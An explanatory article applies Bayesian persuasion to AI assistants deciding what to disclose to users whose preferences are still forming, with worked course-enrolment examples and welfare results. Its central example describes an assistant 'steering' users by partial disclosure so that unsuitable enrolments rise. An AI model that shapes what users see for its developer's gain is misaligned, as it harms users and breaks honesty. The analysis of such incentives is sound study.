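# What an AI assistant should show a person who is still forming preferences: Bayesian persuasion and information disclosure

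## How Bayesian persuasion works

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of information economics, which studies who knows what and how knowledge affects behaviour. A sender, who knows more or can find out more, decides what evidence a receiver sees. The receiver then updates her beliefs and acts. The sender cannot pay, threaten or compel her. The receiver is "Bayesian" because she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. She also knows that the sender chose the evidence to serve its own ends. The theory describes how much the sender can still influence her, and which evidence it would choose to do so.

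An AI assistant is in the sender's position whenever it knows more than its user about a choice she faces and selects which facts, comparisons or reviews to show her. If she is still deciding what she wants, the selection also affects what she ends up wanting. Economists and computer scientists have begun to apply the theory to language models. For example, *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to the standard sender-receiver model, where framing is wording that may shift beliefs in ways that are inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

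Most of the modern literature goes back to two papers. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) studies a sender who draws a "prospect" at random. Each prospect has some profit for the sender and some relevance to the receiver, who sees only the sender's signal about it. The paper shows that the sender typically does best by disclosing only part of what it knows. It sends the same signal for prospects that are profitable but not very relevant as for prospects that are relevant but not very profitable, and the receiver accepts both. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) solves the problem for arbitrary preferences and an arbitrary prior, and its title is now the name for this general version.

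### The pieces and the order of play

The state ω is the unknown fact that matters to the choice. The sender and receiver start with the same prior μ₀, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The receiver then picks an action a. Her payoff u(a, ω) and the sender's payoff v(a, ω) both depend on the action and the state. The model doesn't restrict how v relates to u, so the sender may share the receiver's interests entirely or care only about which action she takes.

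The sender chooses a disclosure policy π, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, lists half a dozen other names for it, including signal, information structure and experiment. Policies range from silence, where the message reveals nothing about the state, to full disclosure, where it reveals the state exactly.

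The sender first picks a policy, which the receiver sees. The state is then drawn from the prior, and a message is drawn from the policy. The receiver reads the message, works out her posterior (her updated probabilities) and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes much the same sequence as background for its simulations of human receivers.

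Bayesian persuasion relies on a strong assumption, that the sender commits to a policy before learning the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes the 2011 sender as one who can choose any experiment and "fully commits to disclosing its outcome"; senders without that power generally achieve less. The assumption is a little weaker than it looks, because the sender need not know the state at all, as long as its messages can depend on it (Bergemann and Morris, *Information Design*, 2019). A doctor who orders a diagnostic test, for example, chooses a disclosure policy without knowing what the patient has. Kamenica offers a reading that fits assistants better. A school may know every student's ability and still give coarse grades; it matters only that employers know the grading policy. With many students, the probabilities in the policy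 become shares of the student body. An assistant that serves many users under one stable set of habits is in much the same position as the school.

Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. Full disclosure by an assistant therefore means telling the user everything it could have found out, though much may still be unknown.

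### A user, a course and an assistant

Suppose a user is deciding whether to enrol on a course. She and the assistant both put the chance that it suits her at 0.3. The right choice is worth 1 to her (enrolling if the course suits her, staying out if it does not), and the wrong choice is worth 0. If p is her current probability that the course suits her, enrolling has an expected value of p and staying out has an expected value of 1 − p, so she enrols if p is at least 0.5. The assistant can find out whether the course suits her. Its developer rewards it only for enrolments.

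If the assistant says nothing, she doesn't enrol, because the 0.3 probability that the course suits her is below the 0.5 she requires, and the assistant earns nothing. If it discloses everything, she enrols only when the course suits her, which is 30 per cent of the time. The assistant can do better than either by always recommending the course when it suits her, and recommending it with probability 3/7 and otherwise advising against it when it doesn't.

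A recommendation then arrives with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the course suits her, given a recommendation, is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough, and she enrols. Advice against the course tells her for certain that it does not suit her, since the assistant never gives that advice about a suitable course. Enrolment has gone from 0 under silence to 60 per cent, twice the share of users whom the course suits. For 100 such users the average numbers are:

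| | Course suits her | Course does not suit her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Assistant advises against it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The user makes no mistake by enrolling. She knows the rule, including the 3/7, and what the developer pays for, and she can work out that half of all recommendations are wrong. Enrolling is still as good as any other option she has at that point.

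This adapts the opening example of Kamenica and Gentzkow. In the original, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must report the full outcome. Under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give a version with a bank regulator who wants to stop a depositor from running.

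The assistant can recommend unsuitable courses at most 3/7 of the time if the user is to follow its recommendations. If it recommended them half the time, it would make a recommendation with probability 0.65, and the posterior probability that a recommended course was suitable would be 0.3 / 0.65, about 0.46. She would ignore the recommendation, and enrolment would drop to zero. At a rate of 0.4, the posterior would be about 0.52 and enrolment 58 per cent. At exactly 3/7 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she breaks the tie in the sender's favour. This assumption matters little, because if she wanted slightly better than even odds, enrolment would fall only slightly.

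Two features of the example hold much more generally. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whenever the sender-optimal policy leads the receiver to take the action that is worst for the sender in every state, she is certain that this action is right for her. They also prove that, with finitely many actions and except in some knife-edge cases, a receiver who still considers every state possible under this policy is indifferent between two actions. So the sender is frank when it has nothing to lose by it, and otherwise gives the receiver just enough evidence to take the action it wants.

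### What the sender can and cannot bring about

After the assistant's message the user's probability is 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.3, her prior. This has to be so. If she could expect, before reading the message, that it would raise her probability on average, she ought to have raised it already. The requirement that posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior goes by the name of Bayes plausibility. With τ(μ) for the probability of reaching posterior μ, it reads

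Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to build a policy that produces any distribution of posteriors meeting this condition. In state ω, the policy sends the message leading to posterior μ with probability μ(ω) τ(μ) / μ₀(ω), where τ(μ) is the overall probability of that posterior and μ₀ is the prior. In the course example, the chance of a recommendation when the course does not suit her is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

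Bayes plausibility also implies that the assistant cannot raise the probability of enrolment above 60 per cent. Any message that leads the user to enrol must leave her belief at 0.5 or above. If such messages arrive with total probability q, they contribute at least 0.5q to an average that equals 0.3, so q is at most 0.6. The assistant can control only how beliefs are spread around that fixed average, and it gains from spreading them because her decision changes abruptly at 0.5. Lowering some users' belief from 0.3 to 0 loses no enrolments, since they would not have enrolled at 0.3, and it lets the assistant raise other users to 0.5 while keeping the average at 0.3.

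The same limits take another form if one thinks about actions in place of beliefs. Take any policy and relabel each message with the action it leads to. If "enrol" was her best response to each of several messages, it remains her best response when she learns only that one of them arrived. Nothing is lost, then, by looking only at policies whose messages are recommended actions, provided that the receiver wants to follow them. That proviso is obedience. In symbols, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

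Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(a′, ω),

where both sums run over the states. The weights μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) matter, because they build in what the recommendation itself gives away.

For the course, let x be the probability that the assistant recommends it when it suits her, and y the probability when it does not. She will follow a recommendation to enrol only if 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, and a recommendation to stay out only if 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x). The second condition holds whenever the first does. The assistant wants 0.3x + 0.7y to be as large as possible, so it sets x = 1 and then y = 3/7. Bergemann and Morris stress that these obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities the sender chooses, which makes the sender's problem a linear programme that computers can routinely solve at moderate size.

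Obedience is harder to satisfy when the receiver has information of her own. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest, and the firm has a private indication of the state that is correct with probability q. The more accurate the indication, the fewer outcomes the government can bring about, and at q = 1 it has no influence. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) notes that the most commonly studied version of the model makes the sender the receiver's only source of information, although in many applications the receiver has other sources that the sender neither sees nor controls. In the course example, a user who had read independent reviews would be harder to persuade.

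### The concave envelope

The sender-optimal policy can be found graphically. Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior μ and acts on it. In the course example, v̂ is 0 while the probability that the course suits her is below 0.5, and 1 from there on. Any policy that produces two posteriors corresponds to two points on the graph of v̂. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points. The best line for the assistant runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

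Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope V, the smallest concave function that nowhere lies below v̂. (A concave function is one that never dips below the straight line between two of its points.) In the example V(μ) equals 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 thereafter. The general result, as the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) writes it, is

V(μ₀) = max E[v̂(μ)] over all τ with E[μ] = μ₀,

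and the sender gains from disclosing something if and only if V(μ₀) > v̂(μ₀). With a prior of 0.5 or more the two are equal. The user enrols unprompted, and the assistant can do no better than keep quiet.

In some cases, the shape of v̂ is enough to find the sender's best policy without a drawing. The sender does best by disclosing nothing if v̂ is concave throughout, and by disclosing everything if it is convex throughout (never rising above the line between two of its points). The step in the course example is neither concave nor convex, which is why the sender discloses only part of the information.

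According to Kamenica, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the method in the 1960s while working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal facts about the American arsenal. For decades it was used only in the theory of repeated games. Drawing v̂ is practical with two or three states but hardly with more, and Kamenica reports a result by Dughmi and Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is, in general, intractable.

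### Blackwell's theorem and the value of information

To judge the sender's policy from the receiver's side, we need a way to say when one policy tells her more than another. The statistician David Blackwell defined one policy as more informative than a second if adding noise to the first's messages can produce the second's. For example, full disclosure about the course is more informative than the assistant's actual policy. If each report of "does not suit her" is changed to "recommended" with probability 3/7, the result is the assistant's policy. No further processing can recover the exact reports, because "recommended" now covers both cases where the course suits her and cases where it does not.

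Blackwell's theorem connects this purely statistical relation to decisions. One policy is more informative than another if and only if every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior, options and payoffs, does at least as well with it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture with worked code, gives the argument for the easy direction. Someone who sees the more informative messages can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with the less informative ones, so she can do at least as well. The converse is harder. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two states, which covers the course example. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof and credited Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes.

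Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. For example, the assistant's policy leaves the user at 0 or 0.5, while another policy might leave her at 0.2 or 1. Both average to 0.3 with suitable weights. A user who would enrol at any chance above 0.1 learns something useful only from the assistant's policy, while a user who insists on at least 0.8 learns something useful only from the other. Under the theorem, one policy is more informative than another only if it serves every such user at least as well.

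Silence ranks lowest in the order, since anyone can produce an uninformative message by discarding the evidence. Information therefore cannot hurt a receiver in expectation if three conditions hold. First, nobody else changes their behaviour because she knows more. Second, reading and using the evidence take no time, effort or money. Third, she updates by Bayes' rule and later acts on the same preferences by which she now judges the outcome. If any condition fails, ignoring the evidence may leave her worse off than never receiving it, or she may be unable to rely on herself to ignore it. Even when all three hold, the guarantee applies only on average. The 30 users in the table who enrolled on an unsuitable course would each have chosen better had the assistant kept silent.

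### Preferences that are still forming

The model can describe a person who does not yet know what she wants by treating her uncertainty as uncertainty about the state. Her payoff function u(a, ω) is fixed, and Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from altering it. Her tastes over outcomes are therefore settled: she would rather take a course that suits her than miss it, and would rather stay out of one that doesn't. But she doesn't know whether this course suits her, so her preference between enrolling and staying out forms as she learns. Kamenica notes in a footnote that, because her payoff depends on the action and the state together, uncertainty about the state is the same thing as uncertainty about her preferences over actions.

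Kamenica and Gentzkow apply Bayesian persuasion to test drives and software trials, where the unknown state is how well the product matches the consumer's taste. The firm decides how long the test drive lasts or which features the free version includes. Its best trial splits consumers into those who become sure that the product is not for them and those who become just keen enough to buy. A car salesman may gain by saying frankly that certain buyers should look elsewhere, because this makes the remaining buyers more willing. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that a shared prior is more plausible for this match than for the product's overall quality. It is also plausible for the course, since the assistant and the user can easily agree, before either has looked into her case, that about three in ten people like her take to it.

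Probably not every preference forms like this, since some messages may change the tastes themselves. But much of what people ask assistants about seems to fit, such as which career, city or instrument they would enjoy.

### Steering

Steering means choosing, for the sender's own gain, a disclosure policy that leaves the receiver worse off than another available policy would. Comparing policies only with silence would clear every sender, because under the three conditions above, no policy leaves the receiver worse off than silence in expectation. An assistant that cannot find out whether the course suits the user does not steer her by failing to say, because it has no policy available that would tell her. Nor does an assistant steer her by leaving out detail because it would only confuse her, since the sender's own gain plays no part in that choice.

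The assistant in the example steers users. If it reported exactly what it found, every user would choose correctly. Instead, it blurs the report because unsuitable enrolments count as much as suitable ones, and 30 users in 100 enrol on a course that does not suit them. It does not deceive a user who knows the policy, because she correctly takes "recommended" to mean that the course has an even chance of suiting her.

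## What the receiver gains from silence, persuasion and full disclosure

Under the sender's policy, a Bayesian receiver expects to do at least as well as under silence and no better than under full disclosure. Blackwell's theorem implies this ranking, but a direct proof is short and also shows when the receiver gains nothing.

Let U(μ) be her expected payoff when she holds belief μ and takes the best action for it:

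U(μ) = maxₐ Σ μ(ω) u(a, ω).

Under silence the receiver takes some action a₀, her default, and gets U(μ₀). After any message she could still take a₀, so U(μ) is at least Σ μ(ω) u(a₀, ω) at every posterior μ. The posteriors average to the prior, so the average of U(μ) over them is at least Σ μ₀(ω) u(a₀, ω), which is U(μ₀). Persuasion is therefore at least as good for her as silence.

For the other half, suppose she learned the exact state after reading the message. She could then choose the best action for that state, so her expected payoff at posterior μ would be Σ μ(ω) maxₐ u(a, ω), which is at least U(μ). The average of this payoff over the posteriors is Σ μ₀(ω) maxₐ u(a, ω), her payoff under full disclosure.

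The proof also shows that she gains more from persuasion than from silence only if some message makes her strictly prefer another action to her default. The ranking assumes that she can use evidence freely and consistently, so full disclosure may not be best for someone with limited attention or weak self-control.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that a receiver still does at least as well as under silence if she moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, as people may do when they distrust algorithmic advice. If a partial update is enough to make her leave her default, the full update would favour the switch even more. Her mistake is to stay with the default too often, which leaves her no worse off than under silence.

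### Why the course assistant keeps the whole gain

In the course example, all 100 users stay out under silence, and 70 of them are right to do so. Under the sender-optimal policy, 30 users rightly enrol and 40 rightly stay out, so 70 users still make the right choice.

| Policy | User's payoff | Enrolment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sender-optimal | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Full disclosure | 1.0 | 0.3 |

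Under silence, 30 users miss a course that suits them. The sender-optimal policy prevents those mistakes but leads 30 other users to take a course that doesn't suit them. The average user gains nothing from this policy, whereas full disclosure would raise her utility by 0.3.

The receiver also gains nothing whenever she has two actions and the sender always wants the same one. If she would take that action anyway, the sender has no reason to say anything. If she wouldn't, her gain from the policy is the probability that she switches, multiplied by the average benefit of switching when she does. The sender does best to recommend the action in some unsuitable cases too, until that average benefit is zero. She is then indifferent between switching and not switching, a result Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally, and with only two actions this means her gain is zero.

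With a third action, the receiver may gain something from persuasion. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a favourable state has probability 0.1. The receiver can do nothing, for a payoff of 0. She can also take a modest action, which gives her 4 in the favourable state and −1 otherwise, or a bold one, which gives her 54 or −51. The sender gets 2 from the modest action and 10 from the bold one. Facing a Bayesian receiver, the sender raises her belief in the favourable state to 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers it to 0. At 0.5, the bold and modest actions both have an expected payoff of 1.5 for her. She gains because the sender has to make the bold action as good for her as the modest one, which at that belief is already better than doing nothing. Her average gain is 0.3, compared with 5.4 under full disclosure.

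### Many decisions at once

Users often ask an assistant about several things at once. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much the receiver earns in that case when the AI sender is misaligned. The state is a string of n bits. The receiver guesses the whole string and earns 1 for each correct bit. The sender, who can see the string, commits to a policy and earns 1 for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is right. For example, there could be n courses, where bit i is 1 if course i suits the user, and the assistant's developer could earn a fee per enrolment. The single-course example is the case n = 1.

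Write pᵢ for the prior probability that bit i is 1, and P for the sum of the pᵢ. From the prior alone, the receiver expects to get R₀ = Σ max{pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ} bits right. Let R and S be the receiver's and the sender's expected payoffs under some policy. The first step of the argument is a trade-off between them:

R + S ≤ n + P.

This follows from adding the receiver's and sender's payoffs for a single bit. If the true bit is 0, they total 1 whatever the receiver guesses. If it is 1, they total 2 when she guesses 1 and 0 when she guesses 0. So the total for each bit is at most 1 plus its true value. In the course example, this limit is 1.3 on average, and both the sender-optimal policy (0.7 + 0.6) and full disclosure (1.0 + 0.3) reach it. Silence falls short because users then miss suitable courses.

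Because of the trade-off, any payoff the sender can guarantee limits what the receiver can get. Yachbes and Tardos find a policy that guarantees the sender a substantial payoff under any prior. The sender draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the receiver both strings without telling her which is real. If the strings differ, she thinks each is equally likely to be real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the chance that the real bit is 1 is at least one half, so she is willing to guess 1. She guesses 0 for bit i only if both strings have a 0 there, so the sender's expected payoff is Σ (2pᵢ − pᵢ²).

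Now let M = Σ min{1, 2pᵢ}. This is the most the sender could get if it could persuade her about each bit separately, as the course assistant gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A little algebra shows that Σ (2pᵢ − pᵢ²) is at least (M + P)/2, and that R₀ = n + P − M. The sender-optimal policy gives the sender at least as much as the two-string policy, so under it

R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = (n + R₀)/2.

Full disclosure would give her n. The bound is midway between her payoffs from silence and full disclosure, so a sender pursuing this objective gives her at most half of what she could gain from its information. Because she can always get half the bits right on average from the prior alone, R₀ is at least n/2, and the bound is at most 3/2 of R₀.

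The figure of 3/2 is an upper bound on her gain. She is guaranteed only R₀, her payoff without the assistant. No prior quite reaches the upper bound, because that would require every bit to be at even odds, and then silence is enough to make her guess 1 everywhere, so her payoff stays at R₀.

When the bits are independent, she gains nothing. The sender can treat each bit like the single course and get the full M, which leaves her with n + P − M = R₀ by the trade-off. If ten unrelated courses each suit her with probability 0.3, she makes seven good decisions on average with or without the assistant. She also gains little when the bits are nearly independent. Suppose every string has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have if the bits were independent with the same pᵢ. Then her payoff under a sender-optimal policy is at most (1 + 2η)R₀, so an η of 0.05 limits her gain to 10 per cent.

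Correlation helps her because a single message has to serve for all the bits, and a message that keeps her in doubt about some may settle others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit prior in which five of the bits are at even odds and the third is 1 with probability 0.4. From the prior alone she expects 3.1 correct bits. The following policy is optimal for the sender, which gets an average of 5 guesses of 1:

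| Recommended guess | True strings behind it (probability) | Bits she gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 (0.1), 100110 (0.1) | 5, 5 |
| 011111 | 001000 (0.2), 010111 (0.2) | 2, 5 |
| 111011 | 100011 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 4 |
| 111111 | 010111 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 3 |

The two strings that lead to the first recommendation agree on the first four bits, so she learns those exactly, but the last two remain at even odds. Overall she expects 3.9 correct bits, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her prior-only payoff. Full disclosure would give her 6.

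Even this gain depends on the sender's goodwill. Under silence, the receiver is willing to guess 1 on the five bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, which also earns the sender 5, so the sender is indifferent between silence and the policy in the table. Yachbes and Tardos measure the receiver's payoff under whichever sender-optimal policy is best for her, which is a reasonable choice for an upper bound. But a sender that optimises perfectly in this example could leave her with 3.1, by staying silent, or with 3.9, by using the table's policy. It would choose the table's policy if it cared even slightly about her accuracy, and silence if communicating lowered its own payoff even slightly. The paper leaves open the best possible constant, which is at least 39/31 and at most 3/2, and the case of a sender that sees only part of the state.

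### What the receiver can do and what she already knows

A receiver can sometimes benefit from having less freedom to act. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, consider a sender that favours one action but would rather the receiver took it when it is right for her. They show that, with two states, a receiver who can take that action less often does at least as well as one who can take it more often. Suppose the course developer earned slightly more from suitable enrolments, and the user's budget let her enrol only 30 per cent of the time. The assistant would then do best to recommend only suitable courses. With three or more states, the result requires further assumptions.

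Having information of her own can leave the receiver worse off, although it seems a more obvious protection. *Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives the example of a school that wants an employer to hire its student. The employer sees the student's grade and then holds an interview. One student in five is good. The employer gains 1 by hiring a good student and loses 1 by hiring a bad one, so she hires if the student is at least 50% likely to be good. The interview correctly identifies whether the student is good or bad with probability p, and the school doesn't see the result.

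When the interview is unreliable, the school does best to set a standard for the good grade that is high enough to convince even an employer whose interview went badly. An employer whose interview went well is then better off hiring than not hiring, which is the source of her gain. Her gain rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to about 0.12 as p approaches 1/√2, roughly 0.71. Beyond that point the school does better to inflate its grades, giving the good grade to about 68 per cent of students instead of 28 per cent, and the grade convinces only employers whose interview went well. These employers are now indifferent about hiring, so the employer's gain drops to 0. It stays there until p reaches 0.8 and then climbs to 0.2, the value of full information, as the interview becomes perfect.

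The ranking still holds in this example. For any fixed grading policy, a better interview can only help the employer, and for any fixed interview, she would like full disclosure best. She loses because the school changes its policy in response to the better interview. Kolotilin shows more generally that with two states, and a sender that can gain from persuasion but cannot get everything it wants, some improvement in the receiver's private information always lowers her payoff. If the information is public, so that the sender can adapt its policy to what she knows, greater precision never hurts her under similar assumptions. A user would then not be made worse off by learning more in ways the assistant can see, but her private research may leave her worse off if it leads the assistant to lower its standards.

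### How one policy divides the gains among users

All these payoffs are averages, and a single policy can have very different effects on different kinds of user. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2023) divide a population into types and study the expected payoff of each type under a given disclosure policy. Their Bayes welfare set contains every combination of these payoffs that some policy can produce.

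The course suits 30 per cent of users and doesn't suit the other 70 per cent, and a user doesn't know in advance which type she is. Under silence everyone stays out, so users whom the course suits get 0 and the others get 1. Full disclosure gives both types 1. The sender-optimal policy gives 1 to users whom the course suits and 4/7, about 0.57, to the others. The Bayes welfare set is the triangle with these three points as its corners. Average welfare is 0.7 at every point on the side from silence to the sender-optimal policy. Moving along that side towards the sender-optimal policy raises welfare for users whom the course suits and lowers it for the others. The floor therefore holds for a user who doesn't know her type, but not for each type separately.

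The general calculation must account for how likely each type is to receive each message, since a user whom the course suits is more likely to get a recommendation than one whom it doesn't. Doval and Smolin multiply a type's welfare at each posterior by μ(θ)/μ₀(θ), the factor by which the message has changed the probability of type θ. The average over all posteriors is then that type's expected welfare. For users whom the course doesn't suit, the message advising against it has probability 0.4 and raises the probability of their type from 0.7 to 1, so their expected welfare is 0.4 × 1/0.7, or 4/7 as before. With this adjustment, the graphical method for one sender extends to many types. One plots the weighted welfare of all the types against the posterior, takes the convex hull of the graph and slices it at the prior.

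Doval and Smolin also work out when some policy makes every type better off than silence does. Such a policy exists if and only if, for any set of weights, a planner maximising the weighted sum of the types' welfare would gain by disclosing something. The course fails this test because silence already gives the users it does not suit their best possible result, so a planner who put all the weight on them would gain nothing by disclosing.

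One of their other examples passes the test, though the information goes to a seller instead of the consumers. An online marketplace tells the seller something about each consumer before the seller sets a price. Consumers value the good at 1, 2 or 3, and 40 per cent are high types, who are more likely to value it highly. If the seller learns nothing, it charges 2, and the high and low types expect a surplus (value minus price) of 0.6 and 0.2. If it learns every consumer's type, it charges the high types 3 and the low types 1, and they expect 0 and 0.6. The marketplace can instead group half the high types with all the low types and tell the seller who the remaining high types are. The seller then charges the mixed group 1, and the high and low types expect 0.7 and 0.6, so both do better than under silence. Another efficient policy would give them 0.8 and 0.4. The choice between these two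 policies depends on how much weight the marketplace gives to each type.

### When the price depends on what she knows

In that marketplace, full disclosure hurts the high types because it informs the seller. A buyer can also lose by learning more herself, if the seller takes her knowledge into account when setting the price. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, consider a monopolist with no costs and a buyer who is unsure how much she values the good and receives a free signal about it. The seller knows how informative the signal is, but not what she learned from it, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

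Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she learns nothing, she will pay up to 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5. The other two rows of the table compare learning her valuation exactly with receiving the signal that is best for her.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance she buys | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
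| Her exact valuation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The buyer-optimal signal | about 0.2 | 1 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |

The buyer does more than twice as well with the partial signal as with exact knowledge of her valuation. The signal spreads her estimates between about 0.2 and 0.87 so that the chance she will pay a price s in that range is 0.2/s. The seller's expected revenue is then 0.2 at every such price, so it has no reason to charge more than the lowest one. She buys at that price whatever signal she receives, including the one time in five when her true valuation is below it. The signal therefore never improves her decision about whether to buy, and she gains from it only because it lowers the price.

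Roesler and Szentes show that no signal can push the seller's profit below this level, about 0.2 in the uniform case. Any division of payoffs is possible under some signal if the seller gets at least that much, the buyer gets at least 0, and the total is no more than 0.5, the average valuation.

If the price were fixed, the buyer would again do better with more information. At a price of 0.2, she would expect about 0.32 if she knew her valuation exactly, slightly more than the 0.3 she gets from the partial signal. She therefore has a reason to find out more if the seller cannot see her do it. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) models a buyer who can privately purchase any signal, at a cost that increases with how informative it is. As that cost falls towards zero, the market converges to the equilibrium that is worst for both buyer and seller among those possible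 when learning is free. An assistant could probably keep prices down by telling shoppers less only if sellers could observe its policy and shoppers could not easily learn the rest elsewhere.

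## Assistant objectives that make full disclosure optimal

The course assistant's developer rewards it only for enrolments, so users end up no better off than if it had said nothing. Under some other rewards, full disclosure is the assistant's best policy. Competition between assistants with different biases can sometimes lead to full disclosure too, but here there is only one assistant.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, suggested on the forum LessWrong that Bayesian persuasion might help people learn from AI systems that could also manipulate them. One reply objected that designers choose the system's reward, so they can penalise it for withholding information. On this view, the harder task is getting the system to tell the truth, which Bayesian persuasion takes for granted. The point about truth is fair, and the results below all assume that the assistant sticks to its policy. But a developer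 can penalise only the omissions it detects, and it often won't know what the assistant could have found out. A reward that makes disclosure worthwhile for the assistant avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting omissions.

### Three sufficient conditions

The strongest condition is shared payoffs. Suppose the sender's payoff is a positive multiple of the receiver's, plus a term that depends only on the state:

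v(a, ω) = k u(a, ω) + c(ω), with k > 0.

Under any policy, the sender's expected payoff is then k times the receiver's, plus the average of c(ω) under the prior. No message can change that average, so the sender and receiver rank all policies in the same order. Full disclosure is best for the receiver, so it is also best for the sender. This holds however large c(ω) is. For example, a developer might earn far more in good years than in bad ones without this affecting what its assistant discloses.

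Full disclosure is also optimal under the weaker condition that, in every state, the action that is best for the receiver is also best for the sender. Under full disclosure she takes that action, so the sender gets the most it can in each state. The two may still disagree about everything else, such as which mistakes are worst.

The last condition, convex value, concerns v̂(μ), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior μ. Write δ_ω for certainty that the state is ω. Any posterior μ is an average of these certainties with weights μ(ω), so if v̂ is convex,

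v̂(μ) ≤ Σ μ(ω) v̂(δ_ω).

The right-hand side is the sender's expected payoff if it brings the receiver to the belief μ and then tells her the state. Telling her the state therefore never lowers the sender's expected payoff, whatever she has already heard, so full disclosure is optimal.

This proof needs only the inequality, which can hold without convexity. For example, it holds when the sender and receiver agree in every state, because the right-hand side is then the average of the sender's best possible payoffs. If the inequality fails at some belief μ, a sender facing a receiver with prior μ does better by disclosing nothing than by disclosing everything. Full disclosure is therefore optimal for every prior if and only if the inequality holds at every belief. Convexity also implies that the sender prefers the more informative of any two policies that Blackwell's order can rank, even if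 neither is full disclosure.

### A bonus for each enrolment

Suppose the developer rewards the course assistant with the user's own payoff plus a bonus b for each enrolment. The assistant's payoffs are then:

| | She enrols | She stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Course suits her | 1 + b | 0 |
| Course does not suit her | b | 1 |

If b is below 1, the assistant wants her to enrol when the course suits her and to stay out when it doesn't. They agree in every state, so the assistant discloses everything, even though it earns more from every enrolment. Its v̂ is not convex, because it jumps up by b at the belief where she starts to enrol.

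If b is above 1, the assistant wants her to enrol either way. It still recommends every suitable course. If it also recommends unsuitable ones with probability y, its expected payoff is

0.3(1 + b) + 0.7[(1 − y) + yb] = 1 + 0.3b + 0.7(b − 1)y.

This is linear in y, so the best y is either 0 or 3/7, the highest rate at which she still follows recommendations. The best y jumps from 0 to 3/7 as the bonus b passes 1, and the user's payoff drops from 1 to 0.7. A developer that gradually raised the bonus from 0 to 0.9 would see no change in the assistant's advice, and so would have no warning that the advice would be different at 1.1.

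Even the assistant with the large bonus tells the truth about courses that suit the user. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a model where the state has two connected dimensions. The sender does best by truthfully disclosing the states in which it and the receiver want the same thing. What it does in the other states depends on how likely the receiver thinks each state is.

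The sudden jump occurs because all unsuitable courses are equally bad. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) study a sender with the same kind of mixed objective when the state varies by degrees. In their model, the receiver gains ω − r if she acts, where ω is the benefit and r is her cost, and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose a course is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the user, and enrolling costs her 0.7. If the assistant knows her cost, it does best to recommend every course worth more than 0.7 − b, as long as she will follow the recommendation. She will follow it only if recommended courses are worth at least 0.7 on average, so the cutoff can't go below 0.4.

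| Bonus b | Recommends courses worth more than | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.4 | 0 |

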